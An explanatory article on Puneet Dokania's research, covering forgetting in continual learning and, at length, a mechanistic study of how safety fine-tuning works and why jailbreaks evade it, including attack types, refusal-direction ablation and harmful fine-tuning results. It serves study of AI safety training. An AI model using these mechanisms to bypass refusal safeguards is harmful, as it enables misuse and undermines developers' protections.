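# Puneet Dokania on safety fine-tuning and reliable machine learning

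## Dokania's career and his work on forgetting in neural networks

Puneet K. Dokania is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford and at Five AI, a British self-driving technology company owned by Bosch. Much of his work concerns the reliability of neural networks and how further training affects the abilities they already have. His most direct contribution to AI safety is "What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning? A Mechanistic Study", a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, on which he is the last of seven authors. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Dokania and his coauthors examined what this training changes inside the models and why jailbreaks still work. This matters because developers who don't know how a safeguard fails can do little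 except patch the jailbreaks that users have already found.

### Career

Dokania wrote a master's thesis in 2012 on predicting when a driver is about to change lanes. From October 2012 to March 2016 he was a doctoral student at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and at the engineering school CentraleSupélec, where M. Pawan Kumar and Nikos Paragios supervised him. His doctoral thesis, *High-Order Inference, Ranking, and Regularization Path for Structured SVM*, is about structured prediction, which means predicting many linked labels together. A typical case is labelling every pixel of a photograph as road, car or sky. Neighbouring pixels usually share a label, so a program that labels each pixel separately ignores useful information.

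By early 2017 Dokania was co-supervising students in the Torr Vision Group, Philip Torr's computer vision group at Oxford. On his homepage in early 2026, he describes himself as a senior researcher in that group and as the global lead of Bosch's work on foundation models for driving. (A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that others adapt to particular jobs.) He also helps Five AI shape its research agenda. His posts appear unchanged since then. The Torr Vision Group does not list him among its former members, and Five AI is still in business. Vimal (2026), in *Five AI wins UK CAM Pathfinder funding for AV simulation tech*, reported in August that the company had secured government money to develop simulators for testing autonomous vehicles. Five AI lists the 2024 safety study and four of the papers on forgetting among its own publications.

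Several doctoral students he worked with at Oxford co-wrote those papers. He formally co-supervised Arslan Chaudhry, who later joined DeepMind, and Jishnu Mukhoti, who had started as his intern. He also worked closely with Ameya Prabhu and Amartya Sanyal, who co-wrote the safety study with him. He has also published with students and colleagues on making networks smaller by pruning (deleting weights) and quantization (storing each weight at lower precision).

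### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network is a calculation that runs in steps called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, which training adjusts, then adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and it feeds the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds one score per label. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Researchers often call the activations in between "features" because they tend to respond to things like edges, textures or wheels.

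Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, computes a number called the loss, which is high when the answer is wrong, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pre-training repeats this over a very large general dataset. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which takes much less computation because the network has already learned useful features.

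The loss on the new data doesn't measure whether the network keeps its old abilities. Old and new tasks share the same weights, so an update that helps with the new task can worsen performance on the old one. This is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Continual learning, also called incremental learning, is the field that tries to train networks on a sequence of tasks without forgetting.

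### Measuring what a network loses

When Dokania began to work on forgetting, research groups were testing their methods under different rules and with different measures. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) tried to make evaluation more consistent by distinguishing a network's forgetting of old tasks from its failure to learn a new one, which they called "intransigence".

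Write a(k, j) for the network's accuracy on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to k in order. Its forgetting of task j at that point is the best accuracy it ever had on the task minus the accuracy it has now:

f(j, k) = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), with the maximum over all earlier stages l = 1, …, k − 1.

The average of f over all earlier tasks gives one figure for the network. Intransigence needs an outside reference. If a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a network that trained on the data of all k tasks together, then

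I(k) = a*(k) − a(k, k).

Forgetting and intransigence both range from −1 to 1, and lower is better. For example, a network that learns four tasks in sequence might have an accuracy on task 1 of 0.7 right after learning it, 0.8 after task 2, 0.6 after task 3 and 0.5 after task 4. Its forgetting of task 1 is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure started from the first score, so it would give 0.2 and leave out the loss of the 0.1 gained from learning task 2. If the network reaches 0.75 on task 4 and a network with access to all the data reaches 0.9, the intransigence on task 4 is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15.

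The two quantities pull against each other. A method that holds the weights nearly still will forget little and learn little. The paper's own method, RWalk, tries to hold still only the weights that matter. While the network trains on a new task, RWalk adds a penalty to the loss:

λ Σᵢ (Fᵢ + sᵢ)(θᵢ − θᵢ(old))²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ(old) is its value at the end of the previous task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is high if a small change in that weight greatly changes the network's output probabilities. The score sᵢ is high if, in earlier training, changes to that weight greatly reduced the loss while changing the outputs only slightly. The penalty keeps weights with high scores close to their old values and leaves the others free to change. RWalk also keeps a few examples from old tasks and mixes them into the training.

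Chaudhry and his co-authors tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which they split into five tasks of two digits each. If the network is told which pair a digit belongs to, the problem nearly disappears. Plain training reaches 90.3% accuracy, and RWalk and two earlier penalty methods all reach 99.3%. If the network has to choose among all ten digits, plain training falls to 38.0%. The two earlier methods, without stored examples, reach only 55.8% and 57.6% because they protect the old digits so well that they hardly learn the new ones. On the new measures, their forgetting is low, at about 0.1, but their intransigence is around 0.8.

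With ten stored images per class, one earlier method's intransigence dropped from 0.8 to 0.05 and its accuracy rose to 78.7%, while RWalk reached 82.5%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, RWalk only slightly outperformed the older methods (34.0% against 33.6%). Chaudhry and colleagues also found that plain training caught up with the penalty methods once the memory held 20 images per class on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-100.

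### GDumb and the trouble with the benchmarks

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) showed that training on stored examples alongside new ones beat specialised methods, even with a single stored example per class. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed giving each task its own small set of directions in the network's internal space, at right angles to those of the other tasks, so that learning one task would disturb the others as little as possible.

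In the same year, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania took the memory idea to its limit in *GDumb*, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". The sampler has a memory with room for k examples, which it divides evenly among the classes that have appeared so far. It stores a new example if the example's class is new or below its share. If the memory is full, it first removes a random example from the class with the most stored examples. It discards everything else in the stream. The learner does no training until a prediction is needed, then trains a new network from scratch using only the examples in memory.

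GDumb therefore does not learn continually, and it has no mechanism against forgetting because it has no trained network to preserve. Prabhu and his co-authors used the same training settings to test it on ten variants of the problem that other researchers had designed for their own methods. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Images in memory | GDumb | Best specialised method |
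|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pass through the data | 500 | 91.9 | 87.9 (GMED) |
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 (ER-MIR) |
| CIFAR-10, one pass, tasks blend into each other | 500 | 45.8 | 29.6 (GSS) |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, then one at a time | 1,000–2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 (PODNet) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, many passes per task | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 (BiC) |
| CIFAR-100, one pass, tester names the task | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 (TinyER) |

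GDumb wins by large margins on benchmarks that the losing methods were designed for. But BiC beats it by more than 18 points when the classes of CIFAR-100 arrive in 20 groups. When the classes arrive one at a time after a first block of 50, GDumb beats BiC's 47.1% by 11 points. Changing the schedule reverses the ranking of the two methods, even though the images are the same. TinyER, which has the best score in the last row, is the simple replay scheme from the 2019 paper.

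Prabhu and colleagues concluded that the field had simplified its problem so much that success meant little. Most benchmarks assumed that tasks come in separate blocks with sharp boundaries, and many gave the network the task's identity at test time. The criticism also applied to Dokania's own 2018 measures of forgetting and intransigence, which assume separate tasks and break down when classes mix over time. Prabhu and colleagues offered GDumb as a baseline that any serious method ought to beat, not as a solution to continual learning.

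This seems right, but part of GDumb's lead on CIFAR-10 may come from CutMix, a technique that pastes pieces of training images into one another and helps when examples are few. GDumb trained with CutMix on every dataset except MNIST. One GDumb training run took 60 seconds on a modest graphics card, while GEM, a well-known rival, needed 5,238 seconds on a faster one. But a system that had to give up-to-date answers all day would have to repeat GDumb's run each time its memory changed.

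Dokania and others later studied continual learning with limited computation or memory. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) let methods store everything but capped the computation at each step. None of the existing techniques tested beat uniform sampling from memory. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) replaced the trained layers with a fixed random transformation of the pixels and stored no examples, yet beat the best earlier method on three of four standard datasets. In that paper's tests, GDumb with 500 stored images had the best score of any replay method on CIFAR-10, at 50.7%, but on CIFAR-100, with five images per class, it scored 8.2% against 15.6% for the strongest replay method.

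These results all date from 2024 or earlier and come from image classifiers, most of them small. They are better read as a history of how researchers tested their work than as a guide to the field's present methods. ML Anthology, a bibliography of the field, lists publications by Dokania for 2025 and 2026 that include a review of foundation models for driving, but none about continual learning.

### What fine-tuning does to a large pre-trained model

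Most of the networks in these experiments were learning small tasks from little or no prior training. Forgetting matters more in a foundation model, because its owner has paid for a very large pre-training run and fine-tuning may spoil part of the result. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues set out to measure this damage in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023; journal version 2024). They mainly studied CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of features and another that does the same for text.

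Forgetting is hard to measure in CLIP because nobody has a list of what it has learned, and the pre-training data is often unavailable. Dokania and his colleagues therefore tested it on other datasets. They froze the image network, trained a single linear layer on its features to classify, for example, German traffic signs, and recorded the accuracy. Then they fine-tuned the image network on something unrelated, such as satellite photographs, and repeated the test. Their measure is the accuracy after fine-tuning minus the accuracy before, and a negative value indicates what they call concept forgetting. They preferred this to directly testing how well CLIP matches images with class names, because fine-tuning can push the image features out of alignment with the text features. A direct test would then count some knowledge as lost even though it is still present in the image network.

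They tried six existing ways of fine-tuning the whole model on ten datasets, and concept forgetting appeared with all six. It was worst after fine-tuning on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. Standard fine-tuning on SVHN lowered performance on the other datasets by an average of 11.1 percentage points. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a much broader dataset with 1,000 classes, the drop was only 1.3 points.

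The methods that forgot least added a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the pre-trained ones. That protection came at a price. On traffic signs, one such version reached 95.0% where fine-tuning without the penalty reached 98.5%. Mukhoti and colleagues argued that the penalty was measuring the wrong thing. Two networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same outputs, so closeness in weights is a poor stand-in for closeness in behaviour. They proposed to penalise change in the features instead:

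total loss = loss on the new task + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

For each of the N training images xᵢ, Φ₀(xᵢ) is the list of activations from the original model, and Φ(xᵢ) is the corresponding list from the model being fine-tuned. The penalty is the average squared distance between them. Each list combines activations from several layers, including early ones. In an experiment, using the last layer alone worked much less well. The method is called LDIFS, for ℓ2 distance in feature space. The penalty uses only images from the new task, but the features also stayed close to the originals on datasets not used in fine-tuning.

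From the same starting point, ordinary fine-tuning on SVHN (house numbers) lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 8.7 points, and LDIFS lowered it by 0.3. With fine-tuning on satellite photographs, the ordinary method lowered it by 3.8 points, while LDIFS raised it by 1.3. LDIFS was only slightly less accurate on the new task (97.0% on SVHN, against 97.5% for ordinary fine-tuning). It had the best average on the other datasets in eight of the ten cases, and that average was a gain in eight of the ten. LDIFS also limited forgetting over a sequence of tasks. After training on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then aerial scenes, its accuracy on SVHN had dropped by 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the best of five established continual learning methods.

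The pattern was similar for other CLIP versions and for three further families of image models, and within each family larger models forgot less. All of these experiments were on image classification, and the authors left language models to future work. They also pointed out that a penalty that preserves what the original model does will preserve its biases and undesirable behaviour along with its knowledge. Safety fine-tuning has to be more selective, changing a language model's response to unsafe requests while leaving its other abilities alone.

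## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a language model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues investigated the mechanism a language model learns from safety fine-tuning and how jailbreaks get around it. Samyak Jain, the first author, worked on the paper as an intern at Five AI. Jain had already studied fine-tuning with Kirk and other colleagues in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024). They found that fine-tuning rarely alters a network's underlying abilities and usually puts a thin "wrapper" over them.

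Developers typically train a language model in three stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Instruction fine-tuning then teaches it to carry out requests, including harmful ones, and safety fine-tuning teaches it to refuse the harmful ones. To isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning, a researcher needs copies of the model from just before and just after that stage. Jain and his co-authors trained their own small models in an artificial language, so they had both versions and knew exactly which requests were unsafe. In their conference slides, they described this controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses", some of which they then checked on Meta's Llama models.

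### The artificial language

A request in this language consists of a task and a text to apply it to. In English, "design" would be a task, and "cycle" or "bomb" would be the text. Whether a request is safe often depends on both parts. Designing a bomb is harmful, for example, but designing a cycle or asking for the history of bombs is not.

The texts come from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. A program starts from a single symbol, replaces it with a randomly chosen sequence that the rules allow, and continues down six levels until only tokens remain. Each request contains 15 to 25 text tokens and two tasks. Each task is a one-to-one mapping that replaces every token in the vocabulary with a particular other token. If the first task turns p into q and the second turns q into r, the correct output for p is r.

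The study defines safety by dividing the symbols at the third level of the grammar into two groups, "safe-dominant" and "unsafe-dominant". Safety fine-tuning uses ten tasks. Eight are safe and two are unsafe for texts generated from safe-dominant symbols, while two are safe and eight are unsafe for texts generated from unsafe-dominant symbols. Two tasks are always safe, two are always unsafe, and the other six depend on the text. This seems a fair imitation of English, where "destroy" is suspicious in most contexts and "design" is not. The correct response to an unsafe request is a row of identical "null" tokens, which represent stock refusals such as "I can't assist".

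A model might learn to substitute tokens one by one without using the rest of the text. To prevent this, the earlier training used four grammars and gave the same task token different mappings in different grammars, so the model had to use the context. Safety fine-tuning used only one of the four.

The model is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has about three million weights in six blocks. Llama-2 7B, a fairly small language model, has over 2,000 times as many weights. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens. Two more layers, together called an MLP, then process each token's activation separately. The first turns 192 numbers into 768, and the second turns them back into 192.

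### Three training methods

Each training example contains a request, a preferred response y⁺ and a less preferred response y⁻. For a safe request, y⁺ is the correct output and y⁻ is the row of null tokens. For an unsafe request it is the other way round. Write ℓ(y) for the loss on a response, which is low when the model gives that response a high probability. The authors compared three methods:

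- Supervised safety fine-tuning makes the preferred response more likely and ignores the other one. It minimises ℓ(y⁺).
- Unlearning also pushes the less preferred response down. It minimises ℓ(y⁺) − γ ℓ(y⁻), where γ sets the strength of the push.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model with its own earlier version, whose loss is ℓ₀. It maximises log σ(β[ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ[ℓ₀(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)]).

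In the DPO formula, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ weight the two brackets. The first bracket is positive if the preferred response has become more likely since safety fine-tuning began, and the second is positive if the less preferred one has. Training widens the gap between them. Because σ flattens out near 1, examples with a wide gap have little further effect on the weights. Unlearning has no similar limit because a loss can grow indefinitely, and the authors settled on small values of γ for it (0.1 and 0.01).

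They ran each method for 10,000 steps at two learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. All six models scored at least 98.6% on safe requests and at least 99.6% on producing null tokens for unsafe requests. The methods differed more in their scores for carrying out unsafe requests, which at the higher learning rate were 5.0% after unlearning, 11.8% after DPO and 51.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

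These figures look contradictory, because a model that almost always refuses can't also comply half the time. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the compliance test supplied the earlier tokens of the forbidden answer and scored only how the model continued. The paper treats unlearning and DPO as the stronger methods, and most of the changes it reports inside the models were larger for those two.

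### Separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs

The first observation concerns activations. For each request, the authors took the activation after the first MLP layer of a block, averaged over the positions where the model produces its response. Call this a(x). They averaged it again over all safe requests to get μ(safe), and over all unsafe ones to get μ(unsafe). Their measure is a difference between two distances:

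τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ(unsafe)‖ − ‖a(x) − μ(safe)‖

If an activation lies 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one, τ is 3. τ is positive when the activation is closer to the safe average and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one.

After safety fine-tuning, the average τ was positive for safe requests and negative for unsafe ones, most clearly in the later blocks. The gap was wider for DPO and unlearning than for supervised fine-tuning. Calculating τ requires knowing which requests are safe, so the authors also ran k-means, which groups points without using labels. In the later blocks, k-means recovered the same two groups.

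The clusters also differ in shape. After DPO at the higher learning rate, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. During training, the unsafe cluster stretched along this direction, while the safe cluster roughly kept its shape.

Clustering alone is weak evidence about the mechanism, and the weights are more informative. The correct next token is the same null token for every unsafe request but varies across safe requests, and activations in the last blocks have to carry information about the next token. A model that refused correctly would therefore probably show some clustering however it worked.

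### New output directions

Let W be the weights of a first MLP layer before safety fine-tuning, and ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes to them. After fine-tuning, the layer's output for an incoming activation a, before the non-linear function, is Wa + ΔWa, where Wa is the original part and ΔWa is the part added by fine-tuning. The second observation relates the directions of ΔW's output to the left null space of W, which consists of the output directions that W cannot produce from any input.

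A layer with two inputs and three outputs is enough to show the idea:

| Output | Old weights W | Weight change ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Third | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

Each output comes from multiplying the numbers in one row of W by the matching numbers in the input and adding the products. The third row of W contains only zeros, so the old weights always give 0 as the third output, and the third output direction is the left null space of W.

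Let (1, 0) be a safe input and (0, 1) an unsafe one. The safe input gives (1, 0, 0) both before and after the change, because ΔW adds nothing to it. The output for the unsafe input changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2), and the old weights could never have produced that last number. The distance between the safe and unsafe outputs grows from about 1.4 to about 2.4, and later layers can use the third number as a signal to produce a refusal.

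The unsafe input's old output is still there, in the first two numbers. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* measures an addition to that output, in directions that the old weights left unused. The abstract describes unsafe inputs as aligned with the "null space" of the weights, which can be misread as saying that the layer erases them. In linear algebra, the null space of a matrix usually means the inputs that it turns into zero.

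Real weight matrices aren't this tidy, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions. An input along vᵢ produces an output along uᵢ with strength sᵢ. For each of the main output directions uᵢ of ΔW, they computed sin θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between uᵢ and the nearest direction W can produce. The sine is 0 if W can already produce uᵢ and 1 if uᵢ lies entirely in the left null space. They counted only W's strongest directions, just enough to make up 99% of the sum of its squared weights.

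In the last two blocks, the safety-tuned models' scores rose gradually during training and ended very high. Jain and colleagues concluded that ΔW and W are nearly orthogonal (at right angles).

A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the layer's shape could make almost any weight change look nearly orthogonal to the old weights. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so W can produce at most 192 independent output directions. At least 576 of the 768 dimensions, or three quarters, must therefore belong to the left null space. A random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length there and would score about √0.75, or 0.87.

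The paper's best answer to this objection is a comparison with a model given further training in following instructions, with no null tokens. That model's weight change scored lower on the same measure. The comparison and safety-tuned models have layers of the same shape, so the shape can't explain the difference. But the comparison model was practising something it could already do, while the safety-tuned models had to learn a new response. The gap might come from learning any new response, related to safety or not. Training a model to give a fixed but harmless reply to some requests would help to settle this.

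The second MLP layer is a better test. It turns 768 numbers into 192, so its old weights could in principle produce every output direction. The left null space consists only of the weak directions that the 99% rule leaves out. If those made up a tenth of the 192 directions, a random direction would score only about 0.32. The paper reports that the weight change in this layer also lies mostly in the left null space, and it again includes ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. The layer's shape can't easily explain that result unless the old weights barely used many of the 192 directions.

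### A response mainly to unsafe inputs

New output directions would help little with refusal if ΔW affected every request equally. For the third observation, the authors took the activation that enters the layer at the last text token, just before the model begins its response, and scaled it to a vector a of length 1. They then computed sᵢ(vᵢ · a) for each of the 15 strongest input directions vᵢ of ΔW. This is how much ΔW adds to the output along the matching direction uᵢ. In the small example, the only input direction is (0, 1) with strength 2, so this value is 2 for the unsafe input and 0 for the safe one.

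The trained models showed a similar pattern. Unsafe requests had a large effect along a few of the strongest directions, while safe requests had close to none. The difference was again greater with DPO and at the higher learning rate. The authors had scaled all activations to the same length, so activation size does not explain the larger effect of unsafe requests. Much of the effect came from those of the layer's 768 outputs whose weights in ΔW lined up best with the strongest input direction.

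These findings describe one layer at a time, and later layers might undo the change, so the paper also compares the activations of the whole model before and after safety fine-tuning. From block to block, the activations for unsafe requests moved further into directions that the original model had not used for those requests. Activations for safe requests did not. Adding larger multiples of ΔW to the original weights also moved the clusters further apart, which is evidence that the weight change causes the separation.

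### Sensitivity to small changes

The fourth observation is about the model as a whole. Let f(x) be the score of the model's top choice for the first token of its response. The authors measured how quickly this score can change when the numbers that encode the input change slightly:

Lip(x) = ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖

This is the length of the gradient, also called the local Lipschitz constant. If it is 3, a shift of length 0.01 in the input can change the score by at most about 0.03. It was computed separately for each request, because a single figure for the whole network would hide any difference between safe and unsafe inputs.

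Safety fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity for unsafe requests and raised it for safe ones. The drop was largest with DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues point out that the preferred responses to unsafe requests are nearly all alike, so the output need not vary much with the input. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that training a model to give any fixed reply might have a similar effect.

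They expected low sensitivity to make models trained with the stronger methods harder to attack, and those models did resist attacks better in their tests. However, the sensitivity measure covers only very small changes, and a jailbreak can reword the whole request.

### Checks on Llama

To test whether these findings hold for real language models, the authors wrote about 50 short safe and unsafe prompts and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 of each kind. They set aside 100 prompts for evaluation. Each prompt pairs a task with an object, such as "teach" with "French" or "poison" with "environment". In the published sample, "design" is the only task that appears in both safe and unsafe prompts. Words like "hijack" and "steal" suggest on their own that a prompt is unsafe, so these prompts are a weaker test of context than the artificial language.

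*What makes and breaks safety fine-tuning?* (2024) compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with the chat versions Meta trained from them. In both pairs, the chat model separated safe from unsafe prompts much more clearly than the pre-trained model. The paper's workshop version, presented in July 2024, describes the findings as validated "wherever possible" on these two models.

The analysis of the weight change was limited for Llama-2 because Meta had not released a version with instruction training but no safety training. ΔW was therefore the chat model's weights minus the pre-trained weights, which mixes the effects of both kinds of training. In every block, most of ΔW's output directions lay largely in the left null space of the pre-trained weights. But the paper describes no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning for Llama-2, so the result is weak evidence about safety fine-tuning in particular.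 The first MLP layer in Llama-2 7B turns 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so even a random direction would score about 0.79 on this measure.

Comparing activations in Llama-2 7B and its chat version is more informative. Between the two models, activations for unsafe prompts moved further into new directions than those for safe prompts, and the difference grew in later layers. Instruction training should affect both kinds of prompt, so safety training is a likely reason for the difference. This supports the third observation only indirectly, since it doesn't isolate what ΔW responds to. The paper reports no Llama test of the fourth observation.

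## Why jailbreaks get past safety fine-tuning

In the models that Jain and colleagues trained, refusal depends on a weight change, ΔW, that responds strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. A jailbreak should therefore work if it keeps the unsafe request but changes the activations enough that ΔW no longer responds. To test this, the researchers attacked their own models and repeated their measurements on the successful attacks.

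### The attacks and their success rates

Two of the attack ideas come from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses. The first, "competing objectives", occurs when a request makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because safety datasets are smaller and less varied than pre-training data, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse, such as another language.

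The artificial language turns these ideas into three tests:

- Mixed-task requests combine a safe task with an unsafe one.
- Mixed-text requests apply a task to text that is partly safe and partly unsafe for that task.
- Unseen-form requests use one of two task tokens that the authors left out of safety fine-tuning. Each has a twin in the safety data that performs exactly the same mapping.

Another attack adds one to ten lists of numbers to the input and optimizes them using the model's weights. The paper gives no success rates for this attack. The table shows the other results, in per cent.

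| Method and learning rate | Plain unsafe: null tokens | Plain unsafe: carried out | Mixed-task | Mixed-text | Unseen-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, higher | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning, lower | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| DPO, higher | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO, lower | 100.0 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Supervised, higher | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
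| Supervised, lower | 100.0 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |

As before, the first two columns need not add up to 100%. The attack columns use the same score as "carried out", so that column is their baseline. Mixing tasks raises the weakest model's score by only about 20 points, from 72.8% to 92.5%, while mixing texts raises the most resistant model's score by 93 points.

The higher learning rate helped against mixed-task attacks with all three methods. It had no effect on the other two attacks with supervised fine-tuning, and those attacks succeeded slightly more often with DPO and unlearning. Training harder on the same examples seems to have improved little beyond refusal of similar requests.

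The unseen-form result is the more informative of the two near-total failures. The models had already learned what the unseen tokens do, so a model that linked refusal to the effect of a task would have refused. These models apparently linked refusal to particular tokens. The mixed-text result is harder to interpret because part of each text is safe for the task, so whether the model should refuse is a matter of definition.

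### How attacks avoid the weight change

The fifth observation in the 2024 study is that successful attacks produce activations very similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW barely acts on them. The small matrix example in the previous section, where ΔW added a third output equal to twice the second input, shows how this could happen.

Suppose an attack changes the unsafe input (0, 1) to (0.96, 0.28), which still has length 1. The third output is 2 × 0.28 = 0.56, compared with 2 for the original input. If later layers refuse only when this number is above 1, the model will answer. Because the input in this example has only two numbers, the attack also removes most of what made it unsafe. But a real activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the content of the request can survive in directions that ΔW doesn't respond to.

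The measurements on the trained models are consistent with this explanation. The gap between the clusters shrank when attacks replaced plain unsafe requests, and it shrank most for the mixed-text and unseen-form attacks, which succeed most often. The model's sensitivity to small changes also moved towards the values for safe inputs, although the two distributions didn't fully overlap. Along its strongest input directions, ΔW had a similar effect on attacks and safe requests. The optimized additions allowed attacks of varying strength, and the activations moved gradually towards the safe ones as more lists were added.

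However, the main analysis includes only successful attacks, and any request that a model answers is bound to resemble safe inputs somewhat in the last blocks. A comparison with failed attacks would have been a better test. The paper partly makes up for this by showing that compliance fell in the safety-tuned models as the distance between the clusters grew, while the model without safety fine-tuning showed no such relationship. All the measurements under attack come from the small models. For real systems, the paper only illustrates the attacks with sample responses from Llama-2 70B chat.

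### Strengthening the weight change

If ΔW causes refusal, adding more of it should cause more refusal. Jain and colleagues replaced the old weights W with

W + αΔW.

At α = 0 this gives the model before safety fine-tuning, and at α = 1 the model after it. The experiments used values up to 1.5. Beyond 1, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning became more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of accuracy on safe requests. The DPO and unlearning models did not improve in this way.

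In the matrix example, α = 1.5 would raise the third output from 0.56 to 0.84 for the attack and leave it at 0 for the safe input. The paper doesn't explain why only the supervised models benefited. Perhaps supervised fine-tuning changed the weights in a useful direction but not by enough, while the other methods had already changed them as much as was useful. If an attack has almost no component along the inputs that ΔW responds to, a larger ΔW will barely change the result.

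Two related experiments support the first part of that guess. Adding the weight change from unlearning to a supervised model lowered the success rate of jailbreaks and preserved accuracy on safe requests. Moving the weights in a straight line from a supervised model to an unlearned one lowered the jailbreak success rate gradually. These results are good evidence that ΔW causes refusal, but weaker evidence about how jailbreaks work, because a stronger push towards refusal might stop some attacks regardless of why they had worked.

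### One refusal direction or several

Researchers have often looked for refusal in the activations of real language models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, at a token just after the user's instruction. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a "refusal direction". As Chua, Wu and colleagues recount in *HARC* (2026), removing this direction from the activations stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also found that optimized additions to a prompt suppress the direction. This is the best support from real models for the idea that such attacks work by keeping the refusal mechanism inactive.

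In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that one direction is too few. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse known jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness of its responses from 0.65 to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts each activation after fine-tuning from the activation before, and used singular value decomposition to split the change into perpendicular directions.

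With supervised fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for the change in each of the first ten layers, but more were needed in later layers, with a peak around the 20th. In later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features such as hypothetical stories and role-play, and some strengthened or weakened the largest one.

This is compatible with the small models of the 2024 study, in which a single direction dominated the unsafe cluster without accounting for all of it. It also means jailbreaks could work in more ways, since an attack could avoid triggering a smaller direction that normally contributes to the main one. But the harmful training examples were jailbreaks, so some of the smaller directions may be specific to those attacks, and ordinary safety training might not produce them.

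### Whether safety has directions of its own

If safety training used its own directions in the weights, developers could protect those directions when fine-tuning the model again. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest output directions of the difference as candidates.

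They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along the candidate directions. As a control, they kept the same number of directions chosen at random from the full set. These are the results for Llama-2 7B:

| Part of the new weight change kept | Maths accuracy after maths training | Harmfulness after harmful training (1 to 5) |
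|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Strongest half of the directions | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Random half of the directions | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| All | 0.30 | 3.41 |

The strongest directions make both kinds of training more effective, and Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that they support learning in general. In this model, though, their advantage over random directions is larger for harmfulness, at 0.52 of a total rise of 1.67, than for maths, at 0.01 of 0.10. The harmfulness advantage nearly disappeared when the training data was mixed and 20% of it was harmful, with scores of 2.15 and 2.09. Removing the candidate directions from the mixed update reduced maths accuracy as well as harmfulness, so it gave no selective protection.

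The candidates might simply have been the wrong directions, so the researchers also compared whole weight changes with one another. Let the columns of Q and R be perpendicular unit vectors along the main output directions of two weight changes, k₁ of them in Q and k₂ in R. Their overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

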